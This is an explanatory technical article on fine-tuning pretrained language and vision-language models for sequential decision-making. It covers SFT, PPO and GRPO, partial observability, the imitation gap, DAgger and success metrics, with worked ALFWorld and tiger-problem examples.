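# Fine-tuning pretrained models into sequential decision-makers, and how they behave in new environments

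## How a pretrained model becomes a decision-maker

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). A vision-language model also takes images as input. Pretraining teaches a network a lot about kitchens, card games and web shops, but gives it no practice at choosing an action, observing the result and choosing again. Fine-tuning for sequential decision-making supplies that practice by training the network further so that its output works as a series of actions, such as moves in a game, clicks on a web page or commands to a robot arm.

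Researchers turn a pretrained model into a decision-maker in two main ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce recorded demonstrations. Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning has the model make its own attempts and makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Both start from a base model, the network before fine-tuning, and both can greatly raise its score on the tasks used in training. It is much harder to predict how the trained model will behave when the rules, tools or surroundings differ from those in training. Most controlled experiments on this use open models with a few billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), far smaller than the leading systems of late 2026.

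### One household task, step by step

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) introduced a simulated home that an agent can explore entirely in text. It has 120 rooms and six types of task, most of which involve finding an object, doing something to it and putting it somewhere. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) used RL to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with seven billion parameters. Their paper, *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, includes a complete run by the trained model in this home, where its task was to heat an egg and put it on a countertop.

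| Step | Observation, in brief | Action the model wrote | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A kitchen with cabinets, drawers, two countertops, a fridge, a microwave | go to fridge 1 | 0 |
| 2 | The fridge is closed | open fridge 1 | 0 |
| 3 | A bowl, a pan, a plate, a potato | go to countertop 1 | 0 |
| 4 | An apple, tomatoes, cutlery, no egg | go to countertop 2 | 0 |
| 5 | Three eggs among other things | take egg 1 from countertop 2 | 0 |
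| 6 | The agent has picked up the egg | go to microwave 1 | 0 |
| 7 | The microwave is closed | open microwave 1 | 0 |
| 8 | The microwave is empty | heat egg 1 with microwave 1 | 0 |
| 9 | The egg is hot | go to countertop 1 | 0 |
| 10 | The same countertop as at step 4 | move egg 1 to countertop 1 | 1 |

Before each action, the model wrote a chain of thought, and a program then extracted the action from the text. At step 1, the model used knowledge from pretraining, reasoning that people commonly keep eggs in the fridge and that it should start there. Its reasoning at step 8 was partly wrong, because it placed the egg on countertop 2 when the model had picked it up three steps earlier. The model still wrote the right command because that command was on a list of allowed ones. A reward that depends only on the final outcome does nothing to correct this kind of error.

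The standard formulation of such a problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). *Fine-Tuning Large Vision-Language Models as Decision-Making Agents via Reinforcement Learning* (Zhai, Bai and colleagues, 2024) gives its five parts in the usual notation: a set of states $S$; a set of actions $A$; the dynamics $P(s' \mid s,a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$; a reward $r(s,a)$; and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and the goal is to find a policy that maximises the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)$. "Markov" means that once you know the current state and action, earlier events don't help predict what comes next.

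From the agent's side, the kitchen does not meet that condition. At step 1 the eggs already lie on countertop 2, but no observation has revealed them. A partially observed decision process (POMDP) covers this case by adding a set of observations and a rule, $O(o \mid s)$, for how likely each observation is in each hidden state. The agent receives only the observation. A good policy must therefore use the history

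$$h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

either directly or by working out from it how probable each hidden state is. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, take the direct route and simply define the state as the record of all earlier actions and observations. This turns the problem back into an MDP, because the full history leaves out nothing the agent could have used. It also suits language models, for which a longer history is just a longer prompt.

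Including the full history can make the prompt very long. Feng and colleagues estimate that an ALFWorld episode can take up to 50 steps and more than 20,000 tokens. Their prompt therefore contains the task, the number of steps so far, the most recent few observations and actions (two, in the example they print), the current observation and the list of allowed actions. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) uses nearly the same template. With a window of two, the prompt at step 8 no longer includes the contents of the fridge, so the Markov property fails again, though this does no harm here. *STAPO* (2026) prints a template with neither the task nor any history. With that template, the agent would almost have to guess at step 10. The observation describes a countertop without an egg, and the list of allowed actions would suggest that the agent is holding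 one, but nothing would indicate whether it is hot.

Models that have not been fine-tuned have trouble keeping track of what they are holding. *ReflAct* (2025) shows a run in which a model given only a prompt has to clean a bar of soap. It walks to the sink without picking up the soap, then tries to use a cloth it does not have, and the environment returns "Nothing happens."

The term "action" is ambiguous. Wolfe points out in *Agentic RL* that every token is an action at the lowest level, while a whole command or tool call is an action at a higher level. The two descriptions are consistent because the probability of a command is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and its log-probability is the sum of their log-probabilities.

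### Learning from demonstrations

SFT needs a set $\mathcal{D}$ of situations $h$, each paired with the action $a^*$ that a demonstrator took. The loss is minus the log-probability the model gives to that action, averaged over the set:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(h,a^*)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid h)\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. If the model gives the demonstrated action a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11; at 0.1 it is 2.3. Training changes $\theta$ a little at a time to bring the average down. When the demonstrations include reasoning, $a^*$ covers the reasoning text as well.

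Programs and other models can also produce demonstrations. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) used a search program to solve small Sokoban puzzles, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them back. They split the solutions into 3,981 pairs, each containing a situation and the move to make. For demonstrations with reasoning, they sampled 16 answers per question from a model already trained on the task with RL and discarded the wrong ones.

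The loss has no term for the consequences of a move, so it penalizes a harmless detour as much as a deviation that permanently traps a box, provided the model gave the demonstrated move the same probability in both cases. It also covers only situations the demonstrators reached, so a model's early mistakes can lead it into unfamiliar positions where it makes more mistakes.

Updating every parameter of a large model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a common way to reduce this in both SFT and RL. LoRA freezes a weight matrix $W$ and adds to it the product $BA$ of two thin matrices, and training changes only $B$ and $A$. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, while at rank 16, $B$ and $A$ together have 131,072, less than one per cent of that. However, at this rank $BA$ can change $W$ along at most 16 independent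 directions.

### Learning from reward

In RL fine-tuning there is no demonstrated action to copy. The model acts, the environment returns a reward $R(\tau)$ for the trajectory $\tau$ (the full record of one attempt), and training seeks to maximise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}[R(\tau)].$$

Nobody can differentiate through a kitchen, so it is not obvious how to improve $J$ by adjusting $\theta$. The policy gradient gets round this. The probability of a trajectory is a product of two sorts of factor, the policy's action probabilities and the environment's own transition probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on $\theta$. What remains is

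$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\left[R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\right].$$

Like the SFT loss, this pushes the model towards the recorded actions, but the model itself produced the recordings and the reward sets the weight of each. With rewards of 1 and 0, this plain version trains the model to imitate its successes and ignores its failures.

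The estimate is very noisy, since every action in a lucky run gets credit. Practical methods therefore replace the raw reward with an advantage $\hat{A}$, which measures how much better an attempt or action turned out than expected. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

#### The clipped update of PPO

Running attempts is expensive, so trainers want several updates out of each batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, noted that doing this naively often produces destructively large changes to the policy. Their method, PPO, tracks the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities, $\rho = \pi_\theta(a \mid h)/\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a \mid h)$, and maximises the average of

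$$\min\left(\rho \hat{A},\ \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\right).$$

If $\epsilon = 0.2$ and an action had a probability of 0.30 before the update, the objective stops rising once that probability reaches 0.36 when the advantage is positive, or 0.24 when it is negative. Because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, the full penalty still applies when the probability has moved in the wrong direction.

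Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at 0.2, and −0.39 with no clipping or other restraint, mostly because of a very low score on one task. The networks had only two layers of 64 units, so these results are weak evidence about language models, but clipping is still used with models of that much larger size.

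#### The penalty for leaving the base model

Clipping limits how much each round of updates changes the policy, but small changes can still add up to a large one over hundreds of rounds. Trainers of language models therefore often subtract a second term, $\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually the model from which RL started. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over actions drawn from the new policy.

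Suppose the base model splits its probability evenly between two actions and training moves this to 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.37. If the action that ends at 0.9 had begun at 0.001, the divergence would be 5.9. The penalty is therefore much larger for behaviour the base model almost never showed than for an action it already took half the time. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) set $\beta$ at 0.04, which makes the two penalties about 0.015 and 0.24. Lin and colleagues leave the term out of their RL objective.

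#### The group-relative advantage of GRPO

PPO usually gets its advantages from a critic, a second network that predicts how much reward to expect from each position. For language models the critic is typically about as large as the model itself, and it is hard to train when the only reward arrives at the end. *DeepSeekMath*, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did away with it. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO) the model makes several attempts at the same task from the same starting point, and the group's own average serves as the expectation:

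$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

If four attempts at the egg task earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{(0.75^2 + 3\times 0.25^2)/4} = 0.433$. The success gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and each failure gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. (Software that divides by three instead of four in the standard deviation gives 1.5 and −0.5.) Every token the model wrote in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage, and training then updates the model with a clipped objective like PPO's.

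If all four attempts fail or all four succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The group then gives no training signal, even if one of the failed attempts came close to succeeding.

GRPO can therefore only build on things the model already does sometimes. Feng and colleagues used groups of eight attempts. Their smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, solved 4.1% of ALFWorld tasks before training. If all tasks were equally hard for it, about 28% of its groups would contain at least one success ($1 - 0.959^8$). In practice the model succeeded often enough to learn, and GRPO raised its success rate to 72.8%. If it had succeeded only once in ten thousand attempts, fewer than one group in a thousand would have contained a success to learn from.

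Giving every action in an attempt the same score also fails to separate useful actions from wasted ones. In the egg run, the unnecessary trip to the fridge got as much credit as taking the egg. GiGPO, a method proposed by Feng and colleagues, also compares different actions taken from the same state in different attempts. With the seven-billion-parameter model, it reached 90.8% on ALFWorld, compared with 77.6% for GRPO and 80.4% for PPO with a critic. Wolfe describes GRPO as the most common choice for training agents, but the developers of GLM-5.2 went back to PPO for long tasks. Their software summarises and splits very long attempts, so attempts at the same task produce different numbers of pieces with very uneven lengths, which makes them awkward to compare as a group.

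### Early history, 2020–2023

Researchers developed these methods over a few years. In 2020 Shridhar and colleagues trained an agent for ALFWorld by imitation, using word representations from the pretrained model BERT. In 2022 *Pre-Trained Language Models for Interactive Decision-Making*, by Shuang Li and colleagues, started a policy from the language model GPT-2 and fine-tuned it on household and grid-world tasks. The same year OpenAI's Video PreTraining learned Minecraft from about 70,000 hours of online video, labeled with key presses that a second model had inferred, and DeepMind's Gato used a single network for 604 tasks, from Atari games to controlling a robot arm. In 2023 Google DeepMind's RT-2 represented robot movements as text tokens so that a vision-language model could produce them, and GLAM, by Thomas Carta and colleagues, trained a language model with PPO while it acted in a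 text version of a grid world. Many agents of that period used a frozen model and a carefully written prompt, with no further training.

### What can change between training and test

The mildest test changes only the task instance. Shridhar and colleagues held out 140 tasks in familiar rooms with the objects rearranged and 134 in rooms the agent had never entered, while keeping the commands and their effects the same. Stronger environment shifts change the problem itself, and it helps to sort them by what they change.

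| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Task difficulty | Training on 6 × 6 Sokoban puzzles with one box, testing on 10 × 10 puzzles with two |
| Wording of the rules | The same puzzle, with the four moves called A, B, C and D in the instructions |
| Observation format | Camera images in place of sentences |
| Action interface | No list of allowed commands, or a tool under a new name |
| Dynamics | A microwave that opens and closes but no longer heats |
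| Whole domain | Training in a household, testing in a web shop |
| Whether the task can be solved | A kitchen that contains no egg, where the right response is to stop and report it |

Real experiments seldom fit a single row. When Lin and colleagues rename the Sokoban moves, the environment also stops accepting the old names, so the wording and the action interface change together. In their card game, where the player must combine four cards to make 24, jacks, queens and kings count as 10 in training and as 5 or 7 in some tests. They also class this as an instruction variation, though it changes which answers are correct as well as how the prompt describes the game. Moving to a new domain changes nearly everything at once. Xi and colleagues say that background knowledge, observations and actions all differ between their environments.

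Bundling matters because a lower score doesn't show what caused the drop. Shridhar and colleagues tested the possible causes separately. Their best text-trained agents solved 35% of tasks in unfamiliar rooms when the test was also in text. When an object detector had to turn camera images into sentences and a controller had to carry out the commands, the figure fell to 10%. With perfect detection and instant movement, it was 26%. About 16 of the 25 points lost therefore came from seeing and moving, and reporting only the first two figures would have made the agents' decisions look far more fragile than they were.

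Two studies can use the same benchmark but give their agents different interfaces. *Multi²* (2026) notes that ALFWorld can optionally supply the list of allowed commands. Feng and colleagues give their agents this list, and Xi and colleagues do not, so their ALFWorld scores are not directly comparable.

### How to count success

The basic score is pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt. (The "avg@8" that Xi and colleagues report is the same quantity, estimated from eight attempts, wherever the reward is simply success or failure.) Two other measures describe repeated attempts, and their names are confusingly alike. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Pass^k, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced, is the chance that all $k$ succeed. If an agent tries a task $n$ times and succeeds $c$ times, the estimates for that task are

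$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

and the benchmark score is the average over tasks. With six successes in eight attempts, pass@1 is 0.75, pass@2 is 0.96 and pass^2 is 0.54.

Pass@k suits tasks such as coding, where a program can test the answers and keep a good one, while pass^k suits tasks such as handling refunds, where the agent needs to succeed with every customer. The two measures can rank agents in opposite order. For example, an agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half has a pass@1 of 0.5, as does an agent that solves each task half the time. With eight attempts, the first agent still scores 0.5 on both measures, while the second has a pass@8 of 0.996 and a pass^8 of 0.004.

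Yao and colleagues found a milder version of this in 2024, when they tested OpenAI's GPT-4o as a customer-service agent for a simulated shop. It succeeded in about 61% of single attempts, and its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task, was about 25%. That drop would be serious for a shop, but pass^8 would have been only 2% if every task had had a 61% chance of success. The higher figure means that the agent solved some tasks nearly every time and that much of its unreliability was concentrated in the rest. *SEATauBench* (2026) combines the two measures by dividing pass^k by pass@1, which here gives about 0.41. Readers need to check which measure a paper means, because *Beyond pass@1* (2026) prints GPT-4o's 25% as "pass@8", which would be the chance of at least one success in eight attempts.

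The main measure of interest in fine-tuning is how much the score changes from the base model's. Xi and colleagues distinguish the held-in change, which is the gain in the training environment, from the held-out change, which is the average gain in environments not used for training. Training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on a simulated web shop raised its score there from 15.3 to 87.9, a held-in change of 72.6 points. Its held-out change, averaged over four other environments, was 6.3 points.

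The size of such differences depends on how well the experimenters prompted the base model. Feng and colleagues tested the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on ALFWorld in three ways before fine-tuning. A plain prompt scored 14.8%. ReAct, which has the model alternate between written thoughts and actions, scored 31.2%. Reflexion, which has the model write notes on its failures and try again, scored 42.7%. Training with GRPO reached 77.6%, which is 63 points above the plain prompt but 35 above Reflexion.

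## Imitating an expert when part of the state is hidden

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to copy an expert's actions, so how well it works in a partially observed problem depends heavily on what the expert could see. In the egg task, an expert who could see the whole kitchen would have walked straight to countertop 2. A model trained on many such walks would learn to go directly to some location, because its training data would contain no examples of searching.

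### Beliefs and the tiger problem

The tiger problem is small enough to work through by hand. In Kaelbling et al. (1998), an agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. The agent receives +10 for opening the safe door, −100 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 for listening. When it listens, it hears a growl from the tiger's side 85% of the time and from the other side 15% of the time.

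The agent can't see where the tiger is, but it can keep a belief $b(s)$, the probability of each hidden state given everything so far. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule turns the old belief into a new one:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s')\sum_s P(s' \mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid b,a)}.$$

The sum applies the dynamics to the old belief, $O$ weights each state by the probability of the observation in that state, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. Listening does not move the tiger, so the sum leaves the belief unchanged here. One growl from the left raises the belief in "tiger on the left" from 0.5 to 0.85, and opening the right-hand door then has an expected reward of $0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -6.5$. A second growl from the left raises the belief to $0.85^2/(0.85^2+0.15^2) = 0.97$.

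| Growls so far | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Value of opening the right-hand door | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | −45 | Listen |
| Left | 0.85 | −6.5 | Listen |
| Right, left | 0.50 | −45 | Listen |
| Left, left | 0.97 | +6.7 | Open the right-hand door |

The last three histories all end with a growl from the left, yet only one of them justifies opening a door. A policy based only on the latest observation must treat all three the same. The belief distinguishes them, and Kaelbling et al. note that once the agent has it, no further detail of the history would help. When the game goes on indefinitely, their best policy is to keep listening until the agent has heard two more growls from one side than from the other. That takes 2.7 growls on average, so the agent earns about 4 per door if later rewards count in full.

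### An expert who can see the tiger

Now suppose the demonstrations come from an expert who can see through the doors. The expert opens the safe door at once, earns 10 every time and never listens.

The learner has to choose its first action before it has heard anything. Half the demonstrations open the left door and half the right, so a model that gives the left door probability $p$ has an average loss of $-\tfrac12\log p - \tfrac12\log(1-p)$. This loss reaches its minimum of 0.69 at $p = 0.5$, and more data will not lower it. The fully trained model therefore opens a door at random, for an expected return of −45. Listening first would give a much higher return, but the model has learned not to listen because no demonstration includes it.

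With enough data, SFT arrives at the expert's behaviour averaged over the states that the history leaves open:

$$\pi(a \mid h) = \sum_s b_h(s)\,\pi^*(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy and $b_h$ the belief after history $h$. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) calls the resulting difference between learner and expert the imitation gap. Averaging does no harm if the history settles what the state is, or if the expert would act the same way in every state still possible. It does the most harm when the learner needs to gather information first, because the demonstrations contain no example of that. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) therefore adds assumptions about what exploring costs. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) proves with another two-state example that a policy distilled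 from a fully informed expert can fall short of the best one available.

Such experts are common in practice. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) describes a two-stage method from robotics and autonomous driving, in which engineers first train an expert that reads the simulator's hidden state, then train a second policy to imitate it using ordinary sensors. In a language-model version, described in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the teacher has a reference answer in its prompt and the student does not. When continuing partial solutions that had gone wrong, a teacher with 1.7 billion parameters recovered a correct answer in 77% of cases, compared with 37% for the student. The paper derives the same averaging result and predicts that copying the teacher where its advantage is large can make the student less certain.

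### Llama 2 trained on optimal play

In *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making*, Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian (2026) chose an expert that cannot see the hidden state either. They fine-tuned rank-64 adapters on Llama-2-7B, an open model Meta released in 2023, using QLoRA, a form of LoRA that also compresses the frozen weights to four bits.

The main task is a small energy-management problem with ten energy levels, from 0 to 9. Working gives a reward equal to the current level divided by 9 and lowers the level by one with probability $p$. Charging gives a reward of $-0.02$ and raises the level by one with the same probability. There are two identical charge actions, to make the choice harder. Each task has its own $p$, drawn between 0.5 and 1. In the partially observed version, the agent sees a reading that matches the true level with probability $q$, instead of the level itself.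 The third version is an ambiguous POMDP, in which the agent has a set of one, three or five candidate models of the world. A parameter $\alpha$ sets how much the agent plans for the worst of them.

An exact or near-exact planner, called the oracle, solved each training task and produced 15 trajectories of 5, 10 or 15 steps. The largest training set had 3,200 tasks, or 48,000 trajectories. The trajectories were written as labelled numbers, and the loss covered every token, so the model learned to predict readings and rewards as well as actions. At test time, the prompt contained two oracle trajectories from the same task, and the model then acted without further training.

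In the partially observed tasks, the oracle plans from a belief and never sees the true level. It knows $p$ and $q$ exactly, while the learner has to infer what it can about them from the examples. Knowing $p$ and $q$ is a much smaller advantage than seeing where the tiger is.

Zhang and colleagues measure the optimality gap, the share of the optimal reward that a policy fails to earn, averaged over 100 new tasks. Their baselines are random play, the base model with the same two examples, and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), a network trained from scratch to predict the oracle's actions. These are the gaps in the fully observed version:

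| Steps | Random | Base model with examples | DPT | Fine-tuned Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.6% | 15.9% | 7% | 3% |
| 10 | 49.6% | 31.1% | 26% | 15% |
| 15 | 46.4% | 43.2% | 43% | 15% |

At 15 steps, the examples alone barely helped the base model, but fine-tuning cut the gap by almost two thirds. In the partially observed version, with ten steps, the fine-tuned model's gap was about 9% with perfect readings, 10% when 80% of readings were correct and 16% when half were. DPT's gaps in the same three cases were 26%, 25% and 22%. In the ambiguous version under full pessimism, the fine-tuned model's gap rose from 15% with one candidate model to 22% with five, and DPT's rose from 26% to 37%.

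It is less clear that the model learned to track a belief. The reward for working is the true level divided by 9, and the history includes past rewards. If those are the actual rewards, as the definitions imply, the agent learns its exact level every time it works, which makes the problem much easier than the tiger problem. The model is also not compared with an agent that simply trusts the latest reading. Small differences should be read with caution too. With perfect readings nothing is hidden, so the task should match the fully observed one at ten steps, yet the gaps are 9% and 15%.

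The 100 test tasks differ from the training tasks only in their values of $p$. Zhang and colleagues also tried $p$ between 0.3 and 0.5, outside the training range, and found gaps of 0%, 6% and 7% at the three horizons. They suggest that these gaps are smaller than in the training range because the tasks may be easier. A model trained with 80% correct readings kept a gap of around 10% when 60%, 70% or 90% of readings were correct. These shifts are mild, and the best policy may hardly depend on them. With two steps left, for example, $p$ affects the best action only at level 1. For every $p$ in either range, it is best to charge at level 0 and to work at level 2 or above.

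The fine-tuned model also depends on the oracle at test time. When random play replaced the oracle's examples in the prompt, the five-step gap rose from about 3% to about 20%. The same dependence affects the Darkroom test, a 10 × 10 grid with a hidden goal cell. A model fine-tuned on 80 goals earned about 87 on 20 new ones, compared with 92 for the oracle, but its prompt contained oracle trajectories for each new goal, so it could infer the goal from where the oracle had stopped. Using this method on a new problem therefore requires good demonstrations of that problem first.

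### Writing the belief down

Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, tested more directly whether a language model can learn the steps between evidence and decision. Their teacher is a program that starts without the hidden answer, keeps a belief about it and asks the question with the highest expected information gain. It therefore demonstrates how to gather information, which an expert that can see the tiger does not. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to copy either the teacher's actions alone or a written summary of its belief followed by its actions.

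| Task and measure | Base model | Actions only | Belief and actions | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden circuits, fully decoded | 0% | 92% | 93% | 100% |
| Films, best one recommended | 3% | 9% | 35% | 41% |
| Secret word, average attempts | 32.0 | 19.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

In the circuit task, the answers to the questions are themselves parts of the solution, so copying actions was enough. In the film recommendation task, the model has to work out a user's hidden preferences from ten comparisons. The model trained on actions alone failed mostly at the last step, turning the answers into a recommendation. Giving it the teacher's questions hardly helped, but applying an ideal calculation to its own questions and answers recovered much of the teacher's success, because those questions had already gathered a good deal of information.

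The skill did not transfer to a new task family. Models trained on two of the families did no better than the base model on the third, within noise, and in one case did worse. Each condition had one training run.

### What the attention theorem covers

Zhang and colleagues also offer a theory of why their fine-tuning works. The action value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on, so an agent that knew these values could pick the action with the largest one. The theory assumes that $Q^*(s,a) = \langle \phi(s,a), w\rangle$, a weighted sum of known features $\phi$, with weights $w$ that change from task to task. Zhang and colleagues call this setting a linear MDP.

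Attention is the operation with which a language model combines information from different parts of its prompt. Adapting a 2024 theorem by Ruiqi Zhang, Spencer Frei and Peter Bartlett, they consider one attention layer whose prompt lists $M$ examples of features $x_i$ with their values $y_i$. After training, the layer's prediction for a new $x$ is

$$\hat Q(x) = \langle x, \hat w\rangle \quad\text{with}\quad \hat w = \Gamma^{-1}\,\frac{y_1x_1 + \dots + y_Mx_M}{M},$$

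where $\Gamma$ approaches the covariance matrix of the features as the training prompts get longer. This is close to ordinary least-squares regression. In effect the layer estimates $w$ from the examples and applies it to the new case, and its expected squared error has a bound with one term that falls as $1/M$ and another that falls as $1/N^2$, where $N$ is the length of the training prompts.

The theorem applies to a single linear layer, which is much simpler than Llama 2. It assumes that the layer is trained directly to predict action values, that the prompts list the true optimal values, and that the features follow a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance in training and testing. Llama 2 has many nonlinear layers, was trained to predict tokens, and saw rewards in its prompts instead of optimal values. The simulations that checked the bound used the formula above, so they don't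 show what happens inside the language model. The claim that the model "implicitly estimates action values" is therefore proved for the linear layer but remains a conjecture for Llama 2.

Getting from accurate values to a good policy also requires the prediction error to stay small in the states the learned policy itself reaches, which imitation does not guarantee.

### Errors that compound

Even when the expert sees no more than the learner, early mistakes can take an imitator into states that no demonstration covers. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that if plain imitation produces a learner with error rate $\epsilon$ in the expert's states, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1, the learner's total cost over $T$ steps can exceed the expert's by up to $\epsilon T^2$.

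One factor of $T$ comes from the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other from the number of steps a mistake can affect. For example, if the loss is 1 at the step of the first mistake and at every later step, a 1% chance of a mistake per step gives an expected loss of about 11 over 50 steps and 37 over 100. Doubling the length therefore more than triples the expected loss. The worst-case formula gives upper bounds of 25 and 100.

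*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. DAgger first trains a policy on expert demonstrations. Then it runs that policy, asks the expert what to do in every state the policy reached, adds the answers to the data and trains again. After enough rounds, the total cost of one of the resulting policies exceeds the expert's by at most about $uT\epsilon$ plus a constant, where $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the states the learner itself reaches and $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

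So the growth is linear only if $u$ stays small as tasks get longer, which requires that the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. In the kitchen, an unnecessary trip to the fridge wastes only a few steps, but in Sokoban, pushing a box into the wrong corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. Then $u$ can be as large as $T$, which makes the bound quadratic again. The method also needs an expert available during training and a learner that can match the expert's answers in the states it visits. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which deep networks don't have.

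Ross and colleagues tried this on two video games. In a kart race on a floating track, training the plain imitator on more laps of expert driving did not make it fall off less often, because the laps were nearly all alike. The DAgger policy stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training. In Super Mario Bros., the plain imitator got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the data contained no example of getting unstuck.

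Later theory has narrowed the difference between the two approaches. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed plain imitation with the log-probability loss that SFT uses. They bounded the error over whole trajectories, whereas the older analysis bounded the average error per step. For a given number of demonstrations, the reward lost grows only linearly with the horizon, provided the expert is deterministic, the same policy applies at every step and the learner's class of policies includes the expert's. Longer demonstrations contain more labelled steps, which can lower $\epsilon$ as $T$ increases. When the expert sees the tiger, the learner's class does not include the expert's policy, because no policy based on growls can match it.

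*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) reports that language-model agents face situations further from their training data as a trajectory goes on, partly because each model's own earlier text becomes its later input. For example, in about 2% of games, the word-guessing model of Li, Chang and Garcia wrongly crossed the secret word off its list, a situation that never occurs in the teacher's records, and then repeated one guess until its attempts ran out.

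*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) applied DAgger to coding agents. A 30-billion-parameter teacher and a smaller student alternated at random within each attempt, with the student acting more often as training went on, and the teacher supplied the correct action at every turn. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, Qwen3-4B solved 11.2% before training, 22.9% after SFT and 27.3% after DAgger, while Qwen3-8B solved 7.7%, 23.4% and 29.8%. In situations the 4B student had reached, the KL divergence between its token probabilities and the teacher's fell from 0.27 to 0.10 under SFT and then rose to 0.126, while under DAgger it stayed near 0.10. The teacher saw the same history as the student, so it had no information that was hidden from the student.

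DAgger worked in the Mario experiment even though the expert had full access to the game's internal state, presumably because the screen shows most of what matters for the next jump. It would not help in the tiger problem, where the expert would still open a door in every state the learner reaches. Even if the learner were forced to listen once, it would then open the door away from the growl 85% of the time and the other door 15% of the time, for an expected reward of −18 before subtracting the penalty for listening. A reward signal would favour listening, but RL cannot reinforce it because this expert has trained the model never to try it.

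## Training a vision-language model by trial and error on card games and household tasks

Zhai and colleagues developed an early full recipe for training a vision-language model by trial and error. They trained the model on demonstrations first and then with rewards, because RL needs some successes to build on. They used LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model that joins an image encoder to a language model, and trained both parts with PPO through low-rank adapters.

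Programs that solve the card games generated 20,000 to 50,000 demonstrations per game. For the household tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4V supplied about 45,000 steps with reasoning. One pass of SFT produced a separate starting model for each task. RL then ran for 15,000 steps in each card game and 5,000 in the household tasks. Because 15,000 steps took about 30 hours, Zhai and colleagues left out image-based Atari games, which usually need two million steps and would have taken half a year.

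### From an image to an update

One of the games, EZPoints, shows two cards and an unfinished formula that the model must complete so that it equals 12. The model receives the image and a prompt that describes the game, lists the possible symbols and specifies an output format. For example, if the cards are a 7 and a 5 and the formula so far is "5", the model writes down the cards and the formula, reasons that 5 + 7 = 12 and that "+" should come next, and ends with the keyword "action" followed by "+".

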